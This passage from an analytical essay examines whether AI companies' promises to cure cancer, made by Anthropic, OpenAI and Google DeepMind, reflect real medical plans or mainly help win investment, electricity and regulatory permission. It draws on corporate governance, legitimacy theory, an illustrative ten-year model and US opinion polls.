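Hassabis has given the clearest account of what the commercial race replaced. In a 2025 interview with the Guardian, reproduced in Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025), he said that he would have preferred to keep the technology in the laboratory for longer, and that his team would then have done more work like AlphaFold and "maybe cured cancer or something like that".

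He explained the plan to Abram the next year. The world's best scientists would have built AGI together, as physicists share the CERN laboratory in Geneva, and would have made sure they understood each step before taking the next. This might have taken a decade or two longer. But patients wouldn't have had to wait for AGI, because specialised systems like AlphaFold could have produced cures and new materials in the meantime.

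Language turned out to be easier for AI than almost anyone had expected. Hassabis said DeepMind had systems roughly as good as ChatGPT, but its researchers were so aware of the flaws that they didn't see how useful people would find the systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google responded by putting Hassabis in charge of all its AI, including consumer products. His experience supports the claim that a developer can't opt out of the race by holding back. In June 2026 he described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a "race to the bottom", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

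However, DeepMind made its greatest contribution to biology before it had any significant consumer products. Google's advertising business paid for the work, which didn't have to earn anything. Dubach's *Do Not Disturb My Circles* compares this arrangement with Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Bell Labs invented the transistor while AT&T had a monopoly. After the US government broke up the monopoly in 1984, AT&T faced more competition, and by 2002 the research staff had shrunk from about 1,300 to 500.

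Dubach concludes that commercial pressure destroys the science that commerce is supposed to fund. The history of Bell Labs supports the narrower conclusion that sales can pay for long-term research when competition leaves a company with money to spare. Google still has that kind of income, but OpenAI is running large losses.

Hassabis also didn't say that the slower path would have cured cancer sooner. He told Abram that competition had brought much faster progress, which helps good uses of AI as well as bad ones. He said competition had also given the public models only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, and millions of users had found flaws that internal testing would have missed. He preferred the slower path mainly because he thinks AGI is too important to build in a hurry.

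The claim about losing the lead is also weak when applied to medicine. If Anthropic fell behind, OpenAI or Google would probably take its place, and their leaders make similar promises about disease. Patients would be worse off only if the company that replaced it cared less about medicine or was worse at it. Anthropic could argue that it would handle dangerous models more carefully than its rivals, which may be a good reason to want it in front, but that argument concerns safety rather than cures.

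### Who can make profit give way

Anthropic's directors must weigh profit, the company's stated public purpose, and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. The law doesn't rank these three, so a company's legal status as a public benefit corporation can't guarantee that it puts its mission before profit.

Delaware law, under which both Anthropic and OpenAI Group are incorporated, also limits who can enforce this duty. Only shareholders can sue over it, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Patients can't sue unless they hold that many shares. A court will normally accept a decision if the directors were well informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would approve it. A shareholder who sued Anthropic for giving chips to programmers instead of cancer researchers would almost certainly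 lose, especially since the company's stated purpose doesn't mention medicine.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power than a dissatisfied shareholder because it has a say over the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The prospectus lists their expertise as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It doesn't list medicine, although the trust's chair has a background in global health.

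The founders' controlling share carries no right to profits. They also own ordinary shares, which do benefit from profits, though their pledge to give most of those shares away weakens their financial incentive. They could make medicine the company's first priority, but a patient or scientist who thought they had neglected it could only try to persuade them.

OpenAI's structure gives outsiders more power. It began as a charity, and American states expect their attorneys general to protect charitable assets for the public. In its review of the restructuring, the Delaware Attorney General's office (2025) aimed to put OpenAI's safety mission ahead of the company's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and make sure the nonprofit got a fair deal, including access to OpenAI's technology. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) keeps the nonprofit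 in control as long as it holds a special class of shares.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, counts 20 concessions that the two states obtained. It considers the most important to be that the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security issues. The OpenAI Foundation can also stop a model's release, according to the coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

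On paper, profit comes second in decisions about safety and security. But the rule doesn't cover prices, advertising or how chips are divided between products and research. If OpenAI's directors had to choose between an advertising system and a drug programme, they would only have to strike the same loose balance as Anthropic's directors.

Critics doubt that the Foundation would use even the powers it has. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control "is illusory because there is no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values". He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. But Altman was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, so future boards have little encouragement to do the same.

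*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that California requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI didn't respond when asked what safeguards would keep the Foundation itself independent.

The Foundation's wealth gives it a reason to be lenient with the company. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) presented the nonprofit's future shareholding as a source of money and technology for its charitable programmes. That is true, but the shareholding also means that the Foundation loses money whenever it makes OpenAI do something unprofitable. If moving chips from advertising to biology lowered OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake would lose $2.6 billion in value, more than twice what the Foundation approved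 in grants over those eight months of 2026.

Google has no comparable structure. According to Abram, Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google specifically because Google promised to let DeepMind concentrate on scientific research. DeepMind still does a lot of science, but Hassabis now also has to run Google's consumer AI, and no outsider could have held Google to its promise.

### Specialised tools and general models

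The defence that commerce pays for cures matters little to patients unless general AI turns out to be a good way to find medicines. Isomorphic Labs is trying to find them mainly with specialised tools. Hassabis told Abram that one system predicts the shape of a protein involved in a disease, and others design a compound and estimate how tightly it will attach to the right spot. The software then checks whether the compound would also attach to any of the roughly 20,000 other proteins in the human body, which could cause side effects. It changes the compound and repeats the process many times, and only the final candidates go to a laboratory. None of Isomorphic's 18 or 19 drug programmes based on this approach had reached human trials by January 2026, so nobody yet knows how well it works in patients.

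Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, thinks such tools deserve more of the money. The institute has campaigned to limit the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, so she isn't neutral. But she has run clinical trials and co-founded start-ups. "It's not ChatGPT that is unlocking that progress," she says in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. She credits scientists who build a model for one problem from carefully chosen data.

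Her examples are systems that find breast cancer in mammograms, predict whether a new compound will be toxic, and help surgeons judge whether they have removed all of a tumour. In each case researchers had a large set of examples with known answers. She says that start-ups and universities, not large AI companies, are developing these tools.

Frontier developers can reply that general models now plan and run parts of real drug programmes. Claude helped coordinate Mithril's experiments at outside laboratories, and it designed protein binders largely by running specialised models. Unlike a protein-folding program, a general model can, to some extent, write to a laboratory, detect that a batch is late and choose what to test next, though Mithril's records show that it also makes mistakes.

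A developer doesn't have to choose between general and specialised AI, because the general model can operate the specialised ones. The useful comparison is between Claude and a competent scientist who has the same tools. Claude's protein binders worked roughly twice as often as usual, which is encouraging, but the usual rate comes from other projects with different targets. A better test would be to give Claude and experienced protein designers the same targets, software and budget, and have an outside laboratory measure both sets.

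AlphaFold is also weaker evidence for specialised tools than it first appears, because few other problems in biology have a public archive comparable to the one it was trained on. If the data don't exist, neither AlphaFold's successors nor a general model can be trained on them.

### Javorsky's case that intelligence is not the bottleneck

Lack of data is central to Javorsky's wider argument in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) that medicine already has more clever people and more knowledge than it can use. By some estimates, she writes, medical knowledge was doubling every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, yet new drug approvals stayed flat and cancer deaths barely changed. Her father died of oesophageal cancer after a diagnosis in 2011, when the five-year survival rate was 20%. Fourteen years later, the rate was 21.9%.

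Some of this is overstated. The 73-day figure was a projection from 2011, and published knowledge can double without the number of useful ideas doubling. American regulators approved about twice as many new drugs a year between 2015 and 2024 as in the 2000s. The cancer death rate has been falling by about 2% a year, though much of that is due to less smoking and earlier detection. Still, drug approvals grew far more slowly than medical knowledge on any measure, so Javorsky is probably right that something else is holding medicine back.

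She thinks the main obstacles are missing measurements, the complexity of the disease, and institutions with the wrong incentives. She told IEEE Spectrum (*Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?*, 2026) that America has a "sick care" system, which starts measuring people only once they are ill. Researchers therefore have little data on the years before a tumour appears, when treatment might be easiest. A new treatment is also of limited use to people who risk bankruptcy to get it.

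A summary of her essay, *AI vs Cancer*, goes further, saying that biological truth "cannot be computed" and "can only be measured". As evidence, it claims that computers covering the whole earth would need the age of the universe to simulate one person for a week. But useful predictions don't require a full simulation. AlphaFold learned from examples, so it can predict a protein's final shape without simulating every movement of its atoms as it folds. The better conclusion is that AI needs measurements to learn from, which is a good reason to pay for more of them.

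Javorsky objects to the opportunity cost of building superintelligence. She expected private investors to spend $540 billion on it in 2026. The National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget was $7.2 billion, or 1.3% of that amount. She would move some of the private investment into measuring biology, large open datasets and AI tools that already help cancer patients.

It isn't clear that the money invested in AI companies would otherwise have funded cancer research. Most people who buy shares in an AI company want a return, and they wouldn't have given the money to a government cancer agency instead. Javorsky argues that biotech's share of investment is at a 20-year low and that AI is drawing money away. But biotech's share can fall because AI investment grew, even if biotech raised as much as before. Higher interest rates after 2021 also hurt companies whose profits are a decade away.

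The trade-off is easier to see in decisions that a developer controls, such as whether to use engineers and chips for advertising or for drug discovery. Dubach cites Stanford research showing that 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2023, up from about 20% two decades earlier, and argues that most of them are now improving chatbots. But AlphaFold's creators worked in industry too, so the work a company assigns its researchers matters more here than whether they left a university.

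General models may also help with some of the obstacles that Javorsky describes. In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she discusses cutting medical bureaucracy as one realistic use of AI. A model that reads and writes can help with that, and Claude already seems to do some of it well. But a model can't settle who owns hospital data or persuade an insurer to cover a treatment.

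### A ten-year comparison with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. It measures progress in "normal years", where one normal year is the amount of medical research that would happen in a year without either plan.

Under the direct plan, society spends money on medical research now, and research runs at 1.3 times its normal pace from the start. Under the other plan, developers spend five years building general AI while research continues at its normal pace, and the AI then makes research ten times as fast. The table also shows the result if slow trials and missing data limit the later pace to 1.5 times normal.

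| Plan | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13 |
| General AI first, tenfold speed-up | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| General AI first, speed-up capped at 1.5-fold | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

With a tenfold speed-up, general AI is far better, overtaking direct spending about two months into year six. With the cap, it's slightly worse after ten years and doesn't catch up until halfway through year 13. The two plans tie after ten years if the later speed-up is 1.6-fold. So with these numbers, the defence can succeed with a speed-up far smaller than Amodei's tenfold.

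The result depends on how long general AI takes to build and how much direct spending speeds up research. If general AI takes eight years instead of five, it has only two years left to catch up, and it must speed up research 2.5-fold rather than 1.6-fold to match direct spending. If general AI takes five years but direct spending doubles the pace of research, the speed-up needed is threefold.

A speed-up cap of about 1.5-fold seems plausible for real drug development if trials don't change. If AI eliminated the time spent on discovery and preclinical work but left trials and review unchanged, an average drug would take 10.5 years instead of 16, which is about 1.5 times as fast. Vas Narasimhan's forecast that development could fall from 12 years to seven or eight implies a speed-up of 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold, a range that includes the tie.

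However, medicine could advance faster even if each trial took just as long. If AI doubled the share of drugs that succeed in trials, as Narasimhan also thinks possible, patients could get twice as many new medicines from the same number of trials. That would count as a twofold speed-up and would favour general AI. But a drug discovered in year six would normally still be in trials in year ten, so the extra research wouldn't have produced more cures by then.

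The calculation also treats the two plans as alternatives, but direct spending could raise the cap on how much general AI speeds up research. Suppose society pays for better data and faster trials during the first five years, which speeds research up 1.3-fold as before. When general AI arrives in year six, that earlier work lets it speed research up threefold instead of 1.5-fold. The ten-year total is 21.5 normal years of research, compared with 13 for direct spending alone and 12.5 for general AI with the original cap.

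A developer that expects powerful AI soon therefore has a strong reason to pay for data and better trials before it arrives. In this example, each increase of one in the cap, say from twofold to threefold, adds five years' worth of progress at the normal rate by the end of the decade. The OpenAI Foundation's grants for public data and Alzheimer's biomarkers fit that reasoning best among the medical funding announced so far.

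## Testing whether the promise serves to win permission

The OpenAI Foundation's grants for data and biomarkers look like preparation for cures. But the promise of cures may mainly help frontier developers get what they need now, such as chips, electricity, land, investment and tolerable regulation. Sociologists and management scholars have long studied how organisations win this kind of acceptance, and their work helps turn this suspicion into testable predictions.

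### What a company needs from the public

Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) describes three forms of legitimacy. A company has pragmatic legitimacy when people accept it because they expect to gain from it. It has moral legitimacy when they think it is doing the right thing, whether or not they gain. It has cognitive legitimacy when it seems so familiar or necessary that they don't think to question it, as few people question whether a city should have hospitals.

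The promise of cures could help win permission in three ways. Someone with a family history of Alzheimer's may support AI out of self-interest, and a healthy neighbour may support it for that person's sake. If both come to believe that nobody will cure the disease without frontier AI, they may stop asking whether companies should build it.

A company can have all the permission it needs even if most people dislike it, as long as they don't try to stop it. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, define legitimacy as the perceived appropriateness of an organisation. They leave out the word "desirable", which Suchman, a co-author, included in his 1995 definition, because it confuses legitimacy with reputation.

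Deephouse and colleagues also use an older distinction between challenges to an organisation's performance and challenges to its values. People who make a performance challenge accept the organisation's purpose but complain that it hasn't achieved that purpose, while those who make a value challenge object to the purpose itself, however well the organisation carries it out.

In his August 2026 post, Amodei treated public distrust mostly as a demand for results, which a real cure for cancer would meet. Constantin reports that an OpenAI employee disagreed, because drug companies constantly deliver advances and are still among the least trusted businesses. She expected people to judge AI companies on prices, lobbying, secrecy and who ends up with the power.

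Emma Pierson, a Berkeley AI professor whom Amodei once mentored, raises an objection that is more about values. She has a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer, so she has more to gain from a cure than most people. But Transformer quotes her as willing to "wait a little longer for a cure" if it means approaching the new technology more carefully.

### Promises that attract support before results exist

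The sociology of expectations studies the effects of promises about a technology before anyone knows whether they will come true. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) quotes Harro van Lente, who wrote that such promises can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions".

Typically, a researcher or company says what a technology will do, and investors and governments who find this plausible provide money. Talented people then move into the field, and rivals make similar promises because they fear missing out. By then the technology has better prospects than at the start, partly because people believed in it. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a collection of research on this process, and *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies the idea to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence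 (AGI).

A promise of cures that wins permission can therefore also help bring about those cures. If it draws biologists and chips into drug discovery, patients may benefit as well as the company.

Promises can also come true decades late. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in people. Its promoters had presented animals as a convenient supply of organs, but the human immune system attacks foreign tissue, and an animal virus might infect the patient. Surgeons first transplanted a gene-edited pig's heart into a living patient in 2022, almost twenty years after the study appeared. The Expectations Network, an academic group founded in 2002, says early promises for new fields often vastly exceed the results. An exaggerated medical promise is weak evidence of bad faith, because biologists who weren't trying to build data centres have made many such promises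 too.

Brown and Michael also argue that expectations vary with a person's distance from the research. Anthropic loosely fits this pattern, since Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who runs its life-sciences work, has been more cautious about AI-designed drugs than Amodei.

Recent critics apply similar ideas to AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can use its future benefits to justify almost any present harm or expense. Its example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed worries about data centres' effect on the climate by arguing that AI had the best chance of solving climate change. The institute, which is critical of large technology companies, adds that people who promised technical fixes in the past at least had to show how those fixes would work. This complaint is unfair to Amodei's 2024 essay,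 which gave reasons for a tenfold speed-up and discussed the obstacles, but it is reasonable when applied to his one-sentence version for investors.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* argues that the people closest to a technology also claim the authority to decide which futures are possible. That makes it hard for a cancer doctor to dispute claims about a machine that only Anthropic or OpenAI can describe. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that hype can return after it fades, which fits what happened to the cancer promise between August and November 2026.

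These works explain how a promise could win support, but they don't measure how much support the promise of cures has won. The AI Now Institute argues that warnings of catastrophe also promote AI, by making it look powerful. That may be true, but if hopeful and frightening statements both count as promotion, no statement could count against the theory. A fair test therefore has to rely more on what developers do than on what they say.

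### What each reading predicts

If the promise serves mainly to win permission, it should appear most often when a company is asking for something. It should also become firmer as opposition grows, lack milestones that outsiders can check, and go far beyond what the company spends on medicine. If the promise describes a plan, we should expect the company to set aside money, name diseases, give dates and report its failures.

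A company could easily fit both lists, because one with a sincere plan would also mention medicine when asking for money, and a cynical one might run a small drug programme for show.

### Stargate, electricity and land

Donald Trump announced the Stargate data-centre project at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after he returned to office. Altman, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank joined him. The companies planned to spend up to $500 billion over four years. Altman predicted that AI would lead to cures at an unprecedented rate. Ellison described AI designing a cancer vaccine for one patient and robots making it in about 48 hours. Trump said he would use emergency declarations to help the project get electricity.

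The federal government then helped the industry. The AI Now Institute reports that the Department of Energy identified 16 federal sites where data centres could be built quickly, and that in April 2025 Trump signed an order to expand coal mining, citing the centres' demand for power.

But Trump probably had enough reason to back the project without the promise of cures. The speakers at the White House also promised more than 100,000 jobs, and the AI Now Institute itself attributes the government's support largely to economic and national security aims.

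Altman linked curing cancer to electricity more directly that September. In *Abundant Intelligence*, he wrote that 10 gigawatts might be enough to figure out how to cure cancer. The day before, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia had announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of data centres. He also wrote that a shortage of compute would force people to choose between curing cancer and tutoring every student on earth, and concluded that "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build".

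This is the clearest example here of using the promise of a cure to argue for something else. It also misdescribed the choice, because OpenAI had other uses for its chips, including Sora, which it launched a week later.

Axios reports that opposition to data centres is often local and includes moratoriums and threatened lawsuits. Lloyd Price, the mergers adviser, described the image the industry hopes to change: "the bad guys are stealing all of the resources but they could help humanity". He thinks real medical advances could make people see AI as an essential public utility. AI would then have cognitive legitimacy, since few people campaign against having a utility such as a water supply.

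The promise of cures is a weak argument at a planning meeting for a data centre, because a new medicine would help people everywhere, while only the neighbours would live with the noise and the power lines. Developers usually offer those neighbours jobs and tax revenue instead. The medical promise is probably more useful in national politics, where officials have to form a view of the whole industry.

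### Calls for faster drug approval

In June 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced its confidential draft prospectus, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Transformer reports that he predicted many more, and better, new drugs and called for reforms to speed approval of the best candidates. He wrote that regulators should take surprising successes seriously and not "adopt a posture of excessive skepticism". In August, Mark Zuckerberg published a manifesto that asked the US government to help by "streamlining how the FDA and other regulators test and approve new treatments".

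These requests differ from requests for electricity because Anthropic had no drug near human trials, so faster approval would help drug companies and patients long before it helped Anthropic. Anyone who believed the ten-year forecast would want this reform, because slow trials are one of the main reasons to doubt the forecast. The requests fit a plan to deliver cures better than an attempt to win permission.

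The call for reform could still help AI companies if the cures don't arrive, because a leader who has already complained about slow regulators can then blame those regulators.

Amodei's essay also asked for limits on his own business. In The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*, Kate Aronoff reports that he called for technical testing and audits, and wanted the government to have the power to block models it considered too risky. But she notes that Anthropic was approaching a $1 trillion valuation, and argues that Amodei, like all chief executives, wants to write his own rules.

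She also thinks Amodei's proposals have little chance of being adopted while Trump is president. If she is right, he risked little by making them. But a company that only wanted to avoid regulation is unlikely to have asked for a regulator that could block its products.

### The share offering and the "license to operate"

Axios cites an August 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was trying to reassure investors before its share offering by talking about a bigger push into health care and biology. This is the best evidence that the promise had a commercial use, because it concerns what the company was telling investors. But it doesn't show that the biology was only talk. Investors would reasonably ask where growth would come from after coding, and Anthropic could point to the biotech start-up it had bought and the laboratory it was building.

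The November investor video contains both the boldest medical promise and the remark that sounds most like an admission that Anthropic needs permission. After his prediction about diseases, Amodei said the company that gets AI's risks right will also be the one with "the license to operate". According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), the rest of the sentence describes a company that society trusts and believes "can build the benefits in the right way".

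Mining companies began talking about a "social license to operate" in the late 1990s, after learning that local opposition could stop a mine that had every legal permit. Amodei was making a similar point about AI, but in his account a company earns the license by handling risks well, not by promising cures, and the license then allows it to develop AI's benefits.

The cures are the main reason society would want anyone to have such a licence, and the video presented them to prospective shareholders in the company that hoped to hold it. In Suchman's terms, the cures appeal mostly to self-interest and careful handling of risk appeals mostly to morality, and Anthropic wants both kinds of support.

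In *Disease relics*, a post on a personal blog, Reece (2026) calls the passage the most compelling justification he has seen for Anthropic's approach. But he doubts it will work, because too much gloom may lead people to distrust every AI company.

### Evidence that the promise is part of a plan

Amodei's gloomy warnings, which bother Reece, are one reason to doubt that Anthropic just wants permission. They give his opponents some of their best arguments, and a company interested only in approval would presumably run cheerful advertisements instead. In August, Amodei rejected the idea that his messages had been disproportionately negative, and put his faith in results rather than talk.

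His refusal to rely on upbeat messages would be stronger evidence if he had kept to it in November. The August post may also have been a way of protecting the promise, since admitting that a promise has become a cliché can make it easier to repeat later. Brown and Michael note that people who promote a new field need to inflate its prospects, but also to step in when the rhetoric starts to damage reputations and investment.

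Some leaders were interested in biology long before they had any reason to seek permission to develop AI. Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and later worked at Stanford's medical school, where he looked for proteins that might reveal cancer. Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Altman has no similar background, though he invested his own money in Retro Biosciences.

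But a leader's past is mainly evidence of sincerity, and DeepMind's actions are more informative. It entered its first protein-prediction contest in 2018, before ChatGPT existed and before data centres were a national political issue, so it can't have started that work to calm the opposition of 2026.

Anthropic's best evidence is more recent: two drug programmes for named diseases, a date before which human trials won't start, and a published account of six errors that Claude made. A company doesn't need to describe its mistakes in such detail to win over the public. Anthropic also kept quiet about buying Mithril Medicine for three months, which suggests a real plan, but it then announced the purchase the day after the date on its public prospectus, which looks like marketing.

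### Scoring the predictions

Nobody seems to have counted how often these leaders mention cures when they are requesting something and when they are not. The first row of the table therefore records only whether each company's best-known medical promise accompanied a request. The third row compares the promise with the medical funding that outsiders can identify. The two readings lead to opposite predictions about dated milestones, so "unmet" in the milestones row supports the reading that the promise serves to win permission.

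| Prediction | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the promise wins permission** | | | |
| It accompanies a request | Met: video for a share sale | Met: post calling for more compute | Unmet: television interview |
| It becomes firmer as opposition grows | Met: fewer conditions in 2026 than in 2024 | Unknown: different speakers, no clear trend | Unknown: too few comparable statements |
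| It far exceeds the medical money | Met | Met | Met |
| **If the promise describes a plan** | | | |
| Medical money of a known size | Unmet: no published budget | Met, but only by the Foundation | Met: $2.1 billion for Isomorphic |
| Work on named diseases | Met: two muscular dystrophies | Met, but only by the Foundation: Alzheimer's | Unknown: diseases mostly undisclosed |
| Dated milestones | Met: human trials in late 2028 at the earliest | Unmet | Met: first human trials by the end of 2026 |
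| Reported failures | Met: six errors by Claude | Unknown: no comparable account | Met: Hassabis moved the trial date |

Meta isn't in the table because the medical work linked to it belongs to the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub. When Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan announced their aim of curing or preventing all disease in 2016, they also offered $3 billion toward it. xAI has said too little about medicine to score.

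The row about money is the least useful, because anyone who promised to end disease would fail its test, including Biohub. It would be more useful if the companies published several years of medical budgets, so that outsiders could see whether spending grew with the promises.

Anthropic fits both readings on most rows, as one would expect of a company that has a real drug programme and also uses medicine to promote itself. However, its two in-house programmes don't cover any of the illnesses Amodei named to investors. These programmes are good evidence that Anthropic plans to develop medicines, but much weaker evidence that it has a plan to eliminate cancer.

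OpenAI's record depends heavily on whether the Foundation's work is counted. The Foundation has named a disease and approved money for it, as a developer planning to deliver cures would. The company has no known medical budget or deadline. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November 2026 that AI would make significant strides in biology and health within 12 to 18 months. The forecast has a date, but almost any laboratory result could fulfil it. He also suggested that AI could eventually make death a choice.

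Google seems the most likely of the developers to have a plan for producing cures, mainly because Isomorphic works only on drug discovery and set itself a deadline specific enough to check. Google may also need less permission from investors than the others, since advertising pays for so much of its work.

### Why timing can't prove motive

Amodei published his policy essay nine days after the draft prospectus, repeated his forecast in August while investors were waiting for the offering, and made his boldest statement in the video promoting the offering. These dates don't prove that the promises serve to win permission, because frontier AI developers are almost always asking for something. If Anthropic was seeking money, power or favourable rules during three-quarters of 2025 and 2026, three medical promises made on random days would all coincide with a request 42% of the time.

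A critic could also find a request behind Hassabis's promise, since Isomorphic announced a $600 million funding round three weeks before his television interview. The table counts the interview as having no request because the money had already been raised, but a looser rule would count it as having one.

The promises and the requests can also have a common cause. When a new model is better at biology, its developer has more reason to talk about cures and more reason to buy chips. The two would then appear together even if nobody was using the promises to justify the requests.

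A company that wanted only permission would mention cures to investors in its share offering, and so would a company with a serious medical plan, since investors would want to hear about it. Suppose the first would do so every time and the second nine times in ten. Someone who thought the two readings equally likely before watching the video should then put the permission-only reading at about 53%, so the video provides almost no evidence for it.

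Many organisations also repeat a promise without calculating what it will gain them. Suchman contrasts research on managers who deliberately use symbols to win support with research on how a society's beliefs shape its organisations. Transformer describes talk of curing cancer as nearly universal among AI chief executives. By 2026 a leader who never mentioned it might have seemed odd, so some may mention it mostly because others do.

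Better evidence of motive would come from cases where the two readings predict different behaviour. Internal documents might show why a company announced a drug programme on a particular day. If a developer let its biologists keep their chips during a shortage, when nobody outside would have noticed the loss, that would suggest the promise was sincere. A company's conduct after it gets what it asked for is also evidence. Anthropic has now sold its shares, so if the promise was mainly a way to sell them, it should appear less often in 2027 and the laboratory should struggle for money.

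## Measuring whom the promise persuades

In his August 2026 post, Amodei wrote that most people think the claim that AI will cure cancer is deceptive. American opinion polls are more mixed. Most respondents want AI to help develop medicines, but most also distrust the leaders of AI companies.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* has the longest series of results on general attitudes toward AI. A year earlier, Pew Research Center (2025) asked specifically about medicines. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers trust in the companies' leaders. Two other autumn polls asked about the speed of AI development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports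 the AP-NORC poll.

| Poll | Who answered | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more excited or more concerned? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% both equally |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 2,505 US adults | How much of a role should AI play in developing new medicines? | 31% big, 35% small, 18% none, 16% not sure |
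| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% not at all |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Nearly all of the increase came before Amodei's October 2024 essay. Concern hasn't come back down during two years of medical promises, although it might have risen further without them.

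### Support for the medicine, distrust of the companies

The two-thirds who want AI to help develop medicines aren't necessarily endorsing frontier developers. The question didn't mention companies, chatbots or powerful AI, so someone thinking of a specialised tool like AlphaFold could answer "a big role". More than half of the supporters chose a small role. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, report slightly more support for using AI to forecast the weather.

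People are warier of AI when it is closer to their own treatment. When Pew asked people to imagine learning that AI had recommended a promising treatment their doctor gave them, 45% said they would feel worse about what the doctor had said and 13% said they would feel better. In 2026, 63% wanted more say over whether AI is used in their care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say*.

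Many people must both support the medical use of AI and distrust the companies. If 66% of the public want AI to help develop medicines and 74% have little or no trust in the companies' leaders, at least 40% must hold both views. That figure is rough because it combines polls taken fifteen months apart.

CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults more directly about the companies' motives in May 2026. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to make scientific and medical advances, but larger majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves and wanted to replace workers. So most people seem to think medicine is one of the industry's aims but not the main one, which is less damning than Amodei suggested.

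The hope of medical advances may still help the industry avoid a complete halt. In September, CBS and YouGov found that very few of 2,051 adults wanted to stop AI completely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* attributes this to optimism about discoveries and a belief that America must compete with China. Responses depend heavily on the wording, though. When Quinnipiac offered the option of stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 30% chose it, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down.

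Few people mention medicine unless a pollster raises it. Pew asked 687 people who had rated AI's benefits to society as high to explain their rating in their own words. 13% gave improvements to health, medicine and scientific research as their main reason, while 41% talked about efficiency. Only a quarter of adults rated the benefits as high, so about 3% of the public volunteered health or science as the main reason for a favourable view.

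Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, thinks the promise is powerful because it makes anyone who wants to slow AI down seem to be letting people die. Supporters of faster development call those lost lives an "invisible graveyard". Few people seem persuaded by this argument so far. In Pew's 2025 survey, 21% were extremely or very concerned that people would miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use AI, while 51% were that concerned about people losing the ability to do things for themselves. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development.

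The promise has not persuaded most people to accept AI data centres nearby, either. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults found that 65% opposed AI data centres in their area, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*.

### How to measure the promise's effect

None of these polls compared people who had just heard the promise with people who hadn't, so none of them measures how much the promise itself changes opinion.

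A pollster could measure the promise's effect with an experiment. The pollster would divide a sample at random, tell one half that AI might cure cancer, tell the other half nothing about medicine, and then ask everyone whether they would accept a data centre nearby. If 40% of the first group and 35% of the second said yes, the promise would have added five percentage points of support.

An ordinary large survey could detect an effect of that size. Pew already splits its samples into halves of about 2,500 people to fit in more questions. Comparing groups that large would usually reveal a real difference of four or five points, but could easily miss a two-point difference.

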